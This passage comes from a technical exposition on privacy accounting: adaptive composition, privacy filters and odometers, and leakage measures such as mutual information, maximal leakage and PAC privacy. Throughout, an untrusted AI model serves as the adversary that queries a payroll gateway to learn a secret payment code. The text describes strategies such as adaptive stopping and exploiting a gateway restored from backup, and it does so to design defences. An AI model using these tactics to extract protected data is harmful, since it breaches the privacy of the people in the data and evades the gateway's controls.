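Their result for δ above zero was weaker. For 20 sessions at ε = 0.1, it multiplied δ by about 61, whereas basic composition for separate releases multiplies it by 20. The following year, Lyu and, independently, Vadhan and Zhang proved that this larger increase is unnecessary. Lyu also proved that privacy losses add for Rényi and concentrated differential privacy, and Vadhan and Zhang covered the trade-off functions on which Gaussian differential privacy is based. Haney and colleagues extended the results to filters and odometers. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes concurrency as adding no extra privacy loss for all common forms of differential privacy. All of these theorems require the sessions to use independent randomness.

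### Data that change in response to the interaction

So far the data in each session have stayed the same while the questions varied. In practice, an untrusted model's output may change the data. If the model reports a bug, the company might correct its payroll table in response, and the model's next question would then be about the corrected table.

Online advertising has the same feedback. Google's Privacy Sandbox included two browser interfaces that gave advertisers noisy totals, such as how much people spent on shoes after seeing a certain ad, without cookies that track people across websites. An advertiser could read one day's totals and change its prices the next day, which would affect who bought shoes and therefore later totals. Ghazi, Harrison and colleagues model this in *On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports* (2024) by letting the adversary choose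 both the next database and the next query after every reply. For one of the interfaces, they compare the resulting transcript with the transcript of a second run in which the system disconnects one ad view from its purchases at every step.

They prove that if the losses for each ad view add up to at most ε and δ on every sequence of databases and queries fixed in advance, the same limits hold against an adversary that chooses them based on earlier answers. The system enforces these limits by capping the total value that one ad view can contribute and the ε allowed for each report. An ad view that contributes half of its cap to a query incurs half of that query's ε.

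The proof is sound, but it gave users limited protection. At the time of the analysis, the service allowed an ε of up to 64 per report. Since e^64 is about 6 × 10^27, the guarantee at that setting ruled out practically nothing. It also covered only the link between an ad and a purchase, because in the model the advertiser already knows about both events. Ghazi and colleagues left out one configuration in which the arrival of a report could by itself reveal that link. The browser used delays and fake reports to obscure the link, but these did not support a formal proof. Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire both interfaces because of low adoption, according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*.

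Ghazi and colleagues count the privacy loss from each reply separately, so their theorem does not capture the smaller total loss possible with tools like the sparse vector technique. Henzinger and colleagues give a more general treatment, in which the adversary sends messages in pairs and each message can be a question or a change to the data. One component checks that the two series of messages count as neighbours. Another holds the hidden bit, which determines whether it passes on the first or the second message of every pair. The definition of neighbours can protect a single update or all the updates that concern one person. For example, if Maria's entry in a payroll table changes every month, protecting each update at ε = 0.1 with δ = 0 guarantees only ε = 1.2 for her whole year.

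Henzinger and colleagues show that, for a fixed list of privacy parameters, interleaving questions and updates across sessions causes no more privacy loss than ordinary composition. *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering* (2026) uses this theorem to combine several private subroutines that run at the same time on changing data. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) builds on the same framework to analyse chains in which one mechanism's output is the next one's input.

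Data that the gateway divides among sessions are an exception. If each employee's record goes into only one of 1,000 sessions, and the data do not change, the total loss for that employee is the loss of one session. This limit can fail for δ once the adversary influences where new data go. In a counterexample by Henzinger and colleagues, each session fails with probability δ, announces at the start whether it has failed, and if so repeats its next input in full. The adversary opens many sessions, waits for one to announce a failure, and directs the sensitive record there. With 1,000 sessions and δ = 10^−6, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million. The limit still holds in full for sessions with δ = 0, and *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) relies on that case. This is a strong reason to use only procedures with δ = 0 when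 a model's output determines how the gateway distributes records.

### What the game grants and withholds

As with a single release, the guarantee holds however much computing power and outside knowledge the adversary has. The adversary also remembers every reply.

However, the replies are the adversary's only source of information about b. It cannot see the gateway's random numbers, time its responses or read an error log that the accounting omits. It also cannot rewind the gateway to try a different question. Vadhan and Zhang stress that their simulation is exact only for a single run without rewinding. If a gateway crashes in the middle of a sparse vector session and restores a backup with the same noisy threshold, the model can test new questions against that threshold, and the original privacy-loss bound no longer covers what it learns.

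The game also restricts how the data change. The adversary chooses each new pair of datasets based on earlier replies, so the hidden bit can influence later data only through replies that the accounting already covers. A payroll manager, however, can change the data after seeing the real table. If the manager raises the whole sales team's pay because Maria's salary looked out of line, her record has affected a dozen others, and a guarantee for one record does not cover what the others reveal about her.

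## Privacy filters and odometers

The composition theorems covered so far require the gateway to fix the number of releases and the ε and δ of each one before the interaction starts. Debugging rarely follows such a plan. A headcount at ε = 0.01 may be too noisy, so the model requests it again at ε = 0.1, or the model may find the bug early and need no more releases. Rogers and colleagues noted in 2016 that every composition theorem known at the time had this restriction, and that people generally overlooked it.

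They give the example of a program that requests one noisy count after another until a count exceeds some threshold. No ε chosen in advance describes this program, because it might run for any length of time. If it stops after k queries, one might then apply a theorem for k queries. Whether that gives a valid bound depends on the theorem and on whether the gateway set a total budget at the start.

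### Definitions

Rogers and colleagues extend the game with the hidden bit by also letting the adversary choose each round's ε and δ, based on the replies so far. The adversary can leave the game by setting both to zero for all remaining rounds, so the game needs no limit on the number of rounds. Let L_n be the total privacy loss after n releases.

A privacy filter works with a budget, ε_max and δ_max, that the gateway fixes in advance. Before each release, the gateway gives the filter the parameters of all previous releases and of the proposed one, and the filter returns "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, for every adversary and whichever dataset is real,

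Pr[ the filter returns "continue" and L_n > ε_max ] ≤ δ_max.

The whole interaction then satisfies (ε_max, δ_max)-differential privacy.

A privacy odometer has no budget, only a failure probability δ. After each release it gives a reading U_n, computed from the parameters used so far. It is valid if, for every adversary and whichever dataset is real,

Pr[ L_n > U_n for at least one n ] ≤ δ.

The words "for at least one n" make this condition demanding, because a single failure probability covers the entire history. Anyone may therefore check the reading at any time and decide to stop.

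Both tools use only the privacy parameters, which the model already knows, so a refusal or a reading gives it no new information. This would not hold if the gateway used the payroll table to choose ε, because that choice would itself be a release of information about the table.

### The adversary that stops when its luck is best

Basic composition remains valid when the parameters depend on earlier replies, because the limit on each release's loss holds whatever happened before. When every δ is zero, the running sum of the ε values used is a valid odometer, and refusing any release that would take the sum above ε_max is a valid filter. When some releases have δ above zero, the gateway also adds up the δ values and stops when their sum reaches a separate limit.

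The advanced composition theorem, however, does not give a valid odometer if the realised values of ε are put into its formula after every release. Rogers and colleagues prove this with an adversary that only chooses when to stop.

Suppose the model again keeps asking whether the last digit of the payment code is odd, and gets randomised answers at the same small ε. Every "odd" adds ε to the evidence for an odd digit and every "even" subtracts ε, so the model can track the total itself. If the number of questions is fixed in advance, the total exceeds the advanced composition theorem's bound with probability at most δ. But the model compares the total with the bound after every reply, and stops the first time the total is higher.

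Suppose the total has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding a bound at each of three checkpoints, after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 questions. The checkpoints are so far apart that the totals are nearly independent, so an adversary that can stop at any checkpoint where the total is over the bound will exceed it about 14 per cent of the time. The proof uses the same idea, with each checkpoint at a fixed multiple of the previous one. There are about ln n checkpoints in n rounds, and each gives the adversary a nearly independent chance to exceed the bound.

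To bring the failure probability back down to δ, an odometer has to allow a failure probability of only δ/ln n at each checkpoint. The square-root term of its reading must then grow like √(Σεᵢ² · ln(ln n/δ)), instead of √(Σεᵢ² · ln(1/δ)) as in the advanced theorem. Rogers and colleagues prove that no odometer can avoid this growth. Leaving constant factors aside, the increase in the square-root term is only about 9 per cent for a million rounds at δ = 10^−6, and it becomes negligible when δ is far smaller than 1/n.

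Rogers and colleagues built a privacy filter, and the number of queries it allows grows at the same rate as under advanced composition, though with worse constants. With a budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10^−6, their formula allows about 580 queries at ε = 0.01 each.

### A filter with almost no overhead

*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) removed most of that loss. Its filter adds up the releases' concentrated differential privacy parameters (at most ε²/2 for a release at ε). The gateway inverts the paper's conversion formula to turn its budget into a total ρ, and refuses any release that would take the sum above ρ.

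The proof follows a quantity M that starts at 1. After n releases, for any fixed t ≥ 0,

M_n = exp( t·L_n − t(t + 1)(ρ₁ + … + ρ_n) ).

By the definition of concentrated differential privacy, the next release multiplies e^(t·L) by at most e^(t(t+1)ρ) on average, whatever has happened so far. Subtracting t(t+1)ρ in the exponent cancels that growth, so M never rises on average. This makes M a supermartingale, like the fortune of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. The optional stopping theorem applies here, so no rule for when to stop playing can raise the gambler's expected fortune above the starting amount.

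So the average of M at the end is at most 1, however the model chooses its queries, their ε values and when to stop. The filter keeps the total budget used at or below ρ, so the average of e^(t·L) is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ). This is the condition for a single release that uses a budget of ρ, and the usual conversion then gives ε_max and δ_max.

For ε_max = 2 and δ_max = 10^−6, ρ is about 0.0676. A query at ε = 0.01 uses 0.00005 of this, so the filter allows 1,351 such queries, compared with 200 under basic composition. At ε = 0.1, each query uses 0.005, so the filter allows only 13, fewer than the 20 that basic composition allows. The model can also switch between the two sizes as it goes. After 1,000 queries at 0.01, it could still make three at 0.1 and then 51 more at 0.01.

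With this budget and equal queries, the filter is the better rule for ε below about 0.068. A gateway whose releases all have δ = 0 can continue as long as either rule permits the next release, because an ε sum of 2 or less rules out any loss above 2.

### Three odometers

Whitehouse and colleagues also replaced the original odometer, whose reading depended on the size of the dataset, with odometers whose readings depend on V, the sum of the squared ε values so far. A thousand queries at ε = 0.01 increase V as much as ten queries at ε = 0.1.

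For any fixed t, the argument about M gives a straight line in V that the loss has a probability of at most δ of ever crossing. The filter odometer is one such line:

U = ½√(2y ln(1/δ)) + (V/2)√(2 ln(1/δ)/y) + V/2.

The gateway sets y, the value of V at which the reading is tightest. The line touches the curve of the advanced theorem at V = y and lies above the curve everywhere else.

The mixture odometer averages over many lines and gives a curve that stays fairly close to the advanced theorem throughout:

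U = √( 2(V + γ) · ln( (1/δ)√((V + γ)/γ) ) ) + V/2,

where γ is another constant to choose in advance. The stitched odometer joins bounds for successive ranges of V:

U = 1.7√( V · (ln ln(2V/v₀) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) ) + V/2.

It gives no finite reading until V reaches v₀.

The table compares them for queries at ε = 0.01 with δ = 10^−6, y = 0.135, γ = 0.01 and v₀ = 0.01. The second column gives the concentrated rule when the number of queries is fixed in advance.

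| Queries | Number fixed in advance | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer | Stitched odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 1,351 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 21.6 | 77 | 23.6 | 24.5 |

When the filter would exhaust a budget of ε = 2, the stitched odometer reads 2.26. It reads 0.26 higher because no budget was named in advance. The filter odometer matches the filter at that point, but it already reads 0.97 before the first query and becomes useless far beyond y. The stitched reading grows most slowly for very large V, though the mixture odometer is slightly tighter in the last three rows. No odometer can be the tightest everywhere, because a bound that is tight early must be looser later.

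These odometers also require a stronger assumption about each release than the filter does. The release's loss must stay within ε except with probability δ, which ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy does not guarantee. The standard conversion from ordinary differential privacy to this condition doubles ε and multiplies δ by 2/(εe^ε), a factor of about 200 at ε = 0.01. Whitehouse and colleagues conjecture that their odometers would fail without the stronger assumption. The two conditions are the same when δ is zero, which is another reason to prefer such releases at the gateway.

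### Is an odometer reading a privacy guarantee?

In the standard definition of differential privacy, ε is a constant fixed before the procedure uses the data. An odometer's reading depends on how the interaction went, so a reading of 2.26 does not mean that the interaction is 2.26-differentially private. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) write in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* that odometers give no "ex-ante" guarantee but can give an "ex-post" one, in which the bound is part of the output.

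The ex-post definition that best fits the odometers above allows the loss to exceed the stated bound with a probability of at most δ, but Räisä and colleagues show that post-processing can break this condition. Suppose the bound is 1. One reply has a loss of exactly 1 and occurs half of the time, while another reveals the secret and occurs once in a million times. The bound fails with a probability of one in a million. If a program then replaces both replies with the same symbol, that symbol has a loss slightly above 1 and appears half of the time, so the bound fails with a probability of one half.

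The damage here is slight, since the loss exceeds 1 by only two millionths and the program has no information beyond the original replies. But a definition that fails so easily is hard to build on. Räisä and colleagues prove that two other ex-post definitions still hold after post-processing. One requires that the loss never exceed the bound, and a running sum of ε values meets this requirement when every δ is zero. The other limits an average like the one in Rényi differential privacy.

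A gateway can also turn an odometer into a filter by fixing a limit in advance and refusing any release that would push the reading past it. The loss then exceeds the limit with probability at most δ, so the whole interaction is differentially private in the usual sense. With a limit of 2, the stitched odometer would stop the model after about 1,070 queries at ε = 0.01, compared with 1,351 for the filter.

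### When exact accounting fails

*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* calls a filter free if the gateway can compare the accumulated privacy loss directly with the budget, as it would for queries fixed in advance, and still get the promised guarantee. Filters are free for pure differential privacy, where the ε values add, for Gaussian differential privacy, where the squares of μ add, and for Rényi and concentrated differential privacy. A recent ledger for cloud language models relies on Rényi filters. With a Rényi filter, the gateway generally has to choose one value of t before it starts, rather than picking the best value afterwards.

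Under an (ε, δ) budget, the filter of Whitehouse and colleagues somewhat overestimates the privacy loss because it converts each query's ε into a ρ and then converts the total back into an ε. With queries at ε = 0.01, it uses up a budget of ε = 2 after 1,351 queries, while exact accounting would allow about 2,000 if the gateway fixed the number of queries in advance.

The natural filter, as the 2026 literature calls it, is not a valid way to recover the difference. With this filter, after each request, the gateway composes the exact loss distributions of all releases so far, including the proposed one, and continues if the result is within the budget. Two releases are enough to show why this fails.

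Suppose the budget is ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The model first receives a randomised answer at ε = 1 about whether the last digit is odd. It can then choose one of two further releases. The first is a lottery that reveals the true answer with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise returns a blank. The second is another randomised answer, at ε = 0.027, which always adds a little evidence. If the model commits to either option in advance, the exact total at ε = 1 is δ = 0.01, so the natural filter permits either one.

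But the model can look at the first answer before choosing. If that answer is "odd", the evidence for an odd digit is already at the limit of 1 and even a slight further hint can push it over, so the model asks for the second randomised answer. If the first answer is "even", the evidence is at −1 and only the lottery could push it past the limit, so the model chooses the lottery. The transcript now needs δ = 0.0127, which exceeds the budget, although the filter approved every step.

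*f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure with trade-off functions (the f in the title), the error-rate curves behind Gaussian differential privacy. When the curves of two possible next steps cross, neither step is more revealing in every situation. An adversary that waits for the first reply can choose whichever step is more revealing in the situation it has reached, but the natural filter only checks each complete path separately.

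Tran and colleagues show that this happens even with subsampled Gaussian noise, the standard tool for training neural networks privately. In their example, the first release is followed by either two moderately informative steps, or one step that reveals very little and one that reveals a lot. Either sequence fits the budget if it is fixed in advance, but choosing between them based on the first release exceeds it. A gateway therefore cannot simply use a numerical FFT accountant as a filter when privacy parameters depend on earlier replies.

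*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* shows that, setting aside some degenerate procedures, the natural filter is free for every budget only if all permitted releases, and all combinations of them, form a single order from least to most revealing. Gaussian releases meet this condition. Pure ε-differentially private releases can be ordered this way individually, but their combinations cannot. Even when the condition fails, an (ε, δ) budget for k releases that treat the two datasets symmetrically still yields a guarantee of (χ(ε + 1), χδ), where χ grows only logarithmically with k for a given budget.

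The paper also fixes this by tracking the remaining budget instead of the amount spent. After each release, the gateway may choose any new remainder that, composed with that release, stays within the old remainder. Every filter built this way is valid. If the remainder is always a Gaussian guarantee, a query at a small ε deducts about ε² from μ², whereas the older Gaussian filter deducted π/2 times as much.

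A guarantee of μ ≈ 0.45 satisfies the budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10^−6. At the new rate, this guarantee covers roughly 2,000 queries at ε = 0.01, compared with about 1,280 at the old rate. Exact accounting without any adaptivity allows close to the same number, so when there are many small queries, full adaptivity barely reduces how many fit in the budget.

### Using the replies themselves

All of these filters use only the releases' privacy parameters or loss distributions, not the gateway's actual replies, which may have leaked far less than the worst case. For example, after 10,000 randomised answers about the last digit, the realised loss is usually below 1.5, while the concentrated rule's bound is 5.8.

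*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) distinguishes three levels of information that a filter or odometer may use. The first is only the plan that existed before the interaction. The second adds the mechanisms invoked so far, and the third adds the requests and replies themselves. The paper proves that each step up can improve a filter or odometer by an arbitrarily large amount.

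To show the value of knowing the mechanisms, they construct a process in which each reply reveals the next mechanism. That mechanism is usually harmless, but with probability one in a thousand it publishes the whole database. A filter that uses this information can stop before the database is published, and allows at least 631 releases on average. A filter that must choose its stopping time in advance allows at most 1.001 on average. Both figures are for δ = 10^−9 and exclude the longest δ fraction of runs, because a filter could otherwise inflate its average by continuing for an extremely long time in those rare cases.

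In another process, most replies leak nothing, but roughly one in a thousand has a loss of plus or minus 1. With a budget of ε = 1, a filter that uses the replies can stop after the first leak, which allows at least 415 releases on average. Without the replies, no valid filter can average more than 1.54 releases. For odometers, the gap can grow without limit. An odometer that reports the realised loss stays within a constant of the true loss on average, while one that uses only the mechanisms overshoots by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Taylor and colleagues designed these extreme cases to separate the levels, and the gain on an ordinary workload may be small.

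Taylor and colleagues describe a filter by Pan, valid for budgets with δ = 0, that refuses a query if any possible reply would take the realised loss past ε. With a budget of ε = 2 and randomised response at ε = 0.01 per answer, the model could keep asking about the last digit until one answer led the other by 200. That would take about 30,000 questions on average, compared with 200 under basic composition. If the model began at even odds, it would then be 88 per cent sure of the digit, the most that ε = 2 permits. The other filters stop much earlier because they must allow for runs of answers more one-sided than the model usually gets.

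#### Why realised loss can mislead

Stopping on realised loss becomes dangerous when δ is above zero. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026), considers a rule that seems safe. Before each release, the gateway uses the realised loss so far to calculate the probability that the next reply will push the total past ε. It releases the reply if that probability is at most δ.

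Suppose each release publishes the secret with a probability of one in a million and otherwise returns a blank. A blank has a loss of zero, so the realised loss is still zero after any number of blanks, and with δ = 10^−6 the next release passes the test. The model can therefore keep requesting releases until one publishes the secret, which is certain to happen eventually. Each test uses the whole of δ, but the realised loss does not reflect this after a blank. A filter that adds up the δ values would stop after one release.

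Taylor and colleagues prove that a filter cannot be both valid for every process and minimally useful if it depends deterministically on only the realised loss and the current release rule, even if it also considers future release rules. In a lottery like this one, these inputs are unchanged after each blank, so the filter must either refuse the first release or allow releases for ever. It could avoid this by also counting releases or by making random choices. Randomness can help a great deal, because it lets a filter permit a risky release with exactly the probability that δ allows.

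*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* does construct a valid filter. The gateway sets a maximum number of releases, N, and divides δ between a risk δ′ for the final release and a small allowance θ for each round, so that

δ′ + θ(1 − δ′)N ≤ δ.

It also decides whether to allow a release before drawing the reply to the previous one. The point at which it stops therefore cannot depend on the most recent reply, and the proof relies on this.

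In a simulation of up to 48 counts with Gaussian noise, this filter usually outlasted the Rényi filter, although an unlucky run of replies sometimes stopped it sooner. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because at every step the gateway must check the risk for all pairs of neighbouring datasets and for every request it might accept next. This may be impractical for a payroll table and a model that writes its own queries, unless the gateway restricts the model to a short list of permitted requests.

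### A separate budget for each record

With a single budget for the whole table, the gateway deducts the largest privacy loss that each query could cause for any record. In 2021 Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic showed that the gateway can instead keep a separate budget for each record, which Tran and colleagues describe as an added flexibility of Rényi filters. If the model asks how many people in the sales team earn more than a certain amount, an engineer's record has no effect on the answer, so the gateway deducts nothing from that record's budget. When the gateway adds Gaussian noise to a total, the deduction for each record is proportional to the square of its contribution. For an employee whose bonus is half the permitted maximum, the deduction is a quarter of the full amount.

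Nobody can list these charges in advance, because they depend on each employee's data and on the model's questions, which it adapts to earlier answers. Individual accounting therefore needs a filter. When a record's budget runs out, the gateway excludes that record from all later answers and keeps using the others.

This protects Maria because a run with her record differs from a run without it only in what her record contributes, and her own filter limits the total privacy loss from that contribution. Given the same transcript, every other record accumulates the same privacy loss in both runs and drops out at the same moment.

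With a budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10^−6 per record, 1,351 headcounts of the sales team at ε = 0.01 could exhaust the accounts of the sales staff while leaving everyone else's untouched. Under a single budget, the same questions would have blocked all further questions about the table. But with separate accounts, later answers become wrong in a way the model cannot detect. A count of the sales team would fall towards zero as its members dropped out, and the gateway could not reveal who had dropped out or publish the remaining balances, since both depend on the private records. The method has no advantage for the payment code when the gateway treats the code as one record, because every question that depends on it draws on the same account.

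## Budgets measured in bits

A budget in ε limits how well the model can distinguish neighbouring secrets. A company might instead want to limit the total information the model has about a secret, for example to five of the payment code's 20 bits. Mutual information, I(S; T), suits such a budget because it is measured in bits. It also applies to secrets that do not belong to any single record, such as the company's average salary.

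### The chain rule and the limit set by message length

For k releases R₁ to R_k, the chain rule gives the total as

I(S; R₁, …, R_k) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁) + … + I(S; R_k | R₁, …, R_{k−1}).

Each term is the information that a release gives to a model that already has all the earlier releases. If the terms ignored earlier releases, the total for the XOR example would wrongly be zero. The model's queries add no terms if it chooses them using only earlier replies and its own random numbers.

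The simplest way to limit every term is to limit the length of the messages. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives the identity I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S). When R is a message, H(R | S) cannot be negative, so the information is at most H(R), which is at most n bits for a message of n bits. The same argument works for each term of the chain rule. A transcript of n bits therefore carries at most n bits of information about anything, however the model chooses its queries.

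This cap requires no noise and no assumptions about the secret, but the gateway must count every outcome the model can distinguish. If the gateway may answer "yes", answer "no" or stay silent, each query can reveal up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The cap does little to protect the payment code, which 20 one-bit answers can reveal. It is more useful for large secrets. A model that receives one gigabyte in total can learn at most a tenth of ten gigabytes of random keys, though it may be able to choose which tenth.

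Security engineers have long set limits of this kind. In 1973 Butler Lampson described covert channels, through which a program leaks data by means not intended for communication, such as varying the load on a shared computer. The capacity of a channel is the most mutual information it can carry per use or per second. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, treated covert channels above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth and those below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Such limits restrict the rate of a leak but not the total, so even at one bit per second, the payment code would leak in 20 seconds.

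### From bits to the chance of a correct guess

Let q be the adversary's best chance of guessing correctly before it sees the transcript, and p its chance afterwards. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, prove that

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I(S; T),

with the mutual information in nats. The guess can concern the whole secret or any part of it.

The proof compares the real adversary with one that receives a transcript generated from an unrelated secret. The second adversary guesses right with probability at most q. Mutual information equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average log-likelihood ratio, between these two situations. Keeping only whether the guess is right is post-processing, which cannot increase the divergence. The left-hand side of the inequality is the divergence after this step.

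For the payment code, q is one in a million, so a budget of one bit (0.69 nats) allows p to reach 6.8 per cent. The bound is exact because a gateway could reach it by publishing the true code with a probability of 6.8 per cent and a random wrong code otherwise. Its message would be 20 bits long but would carry only one bit of information on average.

Xiao and Devadas give a similar example, in which one nat of information about a value drawn from 100 possibilities allows up to a 36 per cent chance of naming it. If the dataset contains 50 such values, drawn independently, and the procedure treats them all alike, one nat about the whole dataset limits the chance of naming each value to 6 per cent.

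### Two programs with similar average leakage

In 2009 Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that mutual information is a poor measure of the danger to a secret. His example, applied to a random 64-bit key, compares two programs:

- Program A publishes the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise outputs the number 1.
- Program B always publishes the last nine bits of the key.

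Program A reveals the entire key one time in eight. After program B's output, the chance of guessing the key is one in 2^55, or about 1 in 36 million billion. Yet B looks slightly worse when measured by average leakage, because it leaks 9 bits and A leaks 8.17.

The guessing inequality holds for both programs. It limits the success rate to at most 13.7 per cent for A, which is close to the true rate, and 15 per cent for B, which is far too high. A sharper formula based only on mutual information would not help, because it would still have to allow for programs like A. Smith found the same weakness in Fano's inequality, an older result of this type. For a program that reveals five bits of a 32-bit secret, Fano's inequality allows a success rate of up to 19 per cent, although the true rate is 1 in 134 million.

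### Min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage

Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. The vulnerability V(S) is the probability of the most likely secret, and V(S | T) is the adversary's average chance of guessing the secret in one try after seeing the transcript. Min-entropy is −log₂ V, and the min-entropy leakage is the amount by which it falls:

leakage = log₂( V(S | T) / V(S) ).

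By this measure, program A leaks about 61 bits and program B still leaks 9. When a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

Min-entropy leakage has weaknesses too. A program that always publishes all but the last three bits of the key leaks almost exactly as much as program A. This second program is more dangerous if the adversary has eight tries, enough to test every value of the missing bits. Program A may be more dangerous if a wrong guess raises an alarm, because with program A the adversary knows when it has the key.

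Smith also worried about how the measure behaves over a series of questions. By this measure, "Is the code 123456?" and "Is the code below 500,000?" both leak one bit. Twenty well-chosen questions of the second kind find the code, while twenty of the first kind raise the chance of guessing it to only 21 in a million. Mutual information distinguishes the two questions even when each is asked only once, since the first carries only about 0.00002 bits. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) later presented bounds for repeated runs and for adaptive composition.

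Min-entropy leakage also depends on how likely each secret was at the start, and it covers only guesses at the whole secret. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, remove both restrictions with maximal leakage:

ℒ = log₂ Σ_t max_s Pr[T = t | S = s].

A maximal leakage of ℓ bits raises the chance of correctly guessing any discrete function of the secret by a factor of at most 2^ℓ. An n-bit message has a maximal leakage of at most n bits, because the sum in the definition of maximal leakage has at most 2^n terms, each no greater than 1. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information. Issa and colleagues show that channel capacity can understate the risk, since it measures only what a receiver can reconstruct reliably.

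*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) shows that maximal leakage adds up even when each query depends on earlier answers. The proof relies on the measure depending only on which secrets are possible, not on how likely they are. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) proves a similar rule for leakage about one chosen statistic of a dataset, such as a company's average salary.

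The table shows what the same budget means for the payment code under each measure.

| Budget | Highest chance of naming the code, mutual information | Highest chance of naming the code, maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 0.11% | 1.007 in a million |
| 1 bit | 6.8% | 2 in a million |
| 10 bits | 55% | 1,024 in a million |

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Maximal leakage is much less useful when the gateway gives many noisy answers. In the earlier example of 10,000 randomised answers at ε = 0.01, each answer has a maximal leakage of about 0.0072 bits, which adds up to 72 bits, more than three times the length of the code. The mutual information is at most ε²/8 nats per answer, or 0.125 nats (0.18 bits) in total. For small ε, maximal leakage grows in proportion to ε, while mutual information grows with its square.

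| Bound after 10,000 answers | Whether the last digit is odd | The whole code |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, 0.125 nats | 74.5% | 1.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5.8 | 99.7% | 0.03% |
| Maximal leakage, 72 bits | no limit | no limit |

If all 10,000 answers concern the last digit, the model's actual success rate is 69 per cent, so mutual information gives a good estimate of the risk to that digit. Differential privacy protects the whole code better, because it limits the factor by which a very small probability can grow. Both bounds hold at once, so the gateway can use the lower one for each secret.

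Mutual information is an average, so a one-bit budget would let the gateway publish the code openly 5 per cent of the time. Keeping the probability of full disclosure below one in a million would require a budget of about 0.00002 bits. Issa and colleagues also object that mutual information has no clear meaning in terms of an adversary's success. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) offers an interpretation in those terms, but mutual information is still an average.

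Maximal leakage also averages over replies. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two procedures for a secret with three equally likely values. Both have a maximal leakage of one bit. The first gives a reply that identifies the secret with certainty one time in six. Under the second, the adversary is never more than two-thirds sure of the secret. The paper therefore measures the leakage of each reply separately, so that a designer can limit it for every reply, for all replies except with probability δ, or on average. This measure requires a known prior, the probability of each possible secret before the interaction. The guarantee with δ can also stop holding after replies are post-processed, as happens with one of the ex-post definitions for odometers.

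### PAC privacy

PAC privacy, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, uses a budget of mutual information to decide how much noise to add. In Xiao and Devadas's definition, the secret is drawn from a probability distribution, and the adversary knows both that distribution and the procedure that produces the release. The guarantee limits the adversary's chance of meeting a given criterion for success, such as identifying a record in the dataset.

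The gateway can run the procedure on many possible secrets and measure how much the answers vary, without having to analyse the procedure mathematically. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states that if the answer is a single number with variance v across secrets, adding Gaussian noise with variance v/(2B) limits the leakage to B nats. This works because Gaussian noise with variance σ² limits the leakage to ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), which is at most v/(2σ²).

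Under PAC privacy, an answer that is nearly the same for every plausible secret needs very little noise. Differential privacy instead bases the amount of noise on the largest change that one record could cause in any dataset, however implausible. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) notes that PAC privacy may need less noise because it makes assumptions about how the data arose.

#### Why separate limits fail

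These assumptions cause problems over a series of queries, because the adversary's beliefs change. Suppose the gateway allows 0.01 nats per release, and the model asks for a number that is 1 if the code is 123456 and 0 otherwise. With a million equally likely codes, the variance of the answer is about one millionth, so the rule adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.007. This is safe on average, since the answer is almost certainly 0.

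Now suppose that earlier replies happen to have left only two candidates, 123456 and 654321. The same query with the same noise would reveal which one is right and leak a full bit. The gateway had limited I(S; R₂), but the chain rule requires a limit on I(S; R₂ | R₁). If the gateway instead calculated the variance given the earlier replies, it would get 0.25 and add noise with a standard deviation of 3.5, enough to hide the answer.

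*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to solve this problem, which limited the leakage of each release under both the original distribution and the worst possible belief. With a loose worst-case limit, the bound on total leakage grew with the square of the number of queries. A tight limit made the bound grow linearly, but required about as much noise as differential privacy.

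#### Tracking the adversary's belief

Zhu and colleagues make the gateway keep its own copy of what an ideal adversary would believe. The gateway draws the secret S once from the prior distribution P₀ and keeps it for the whole interaction. For a query with a numerical answer, each round t has four steps:

1. The model chooses a query M_t.
2. The gateway calculates M_t(s) for every possible secret s, and finds the variance v_t of these answers, weighted by its current belief P_{t−1}.
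3. It adds Gaussian noise with variance σ_t² = v_t/(2b), where b is the budget per query in nats, and releases the result R_t.
4. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule: P_t(s) ∝ P_{t−1}(s) · exp( −(R_t − M_t(s))² / (2σ_t²) ).

The gateway calculates the belief only from the prior, the queries and the replies, so an adversary that knows the prior could do the same calculation. Such an adversary therefore learns nothing new from the noise level. Zhu and colleagues prove that P_t is exactly the belief of the best-informed adversary.

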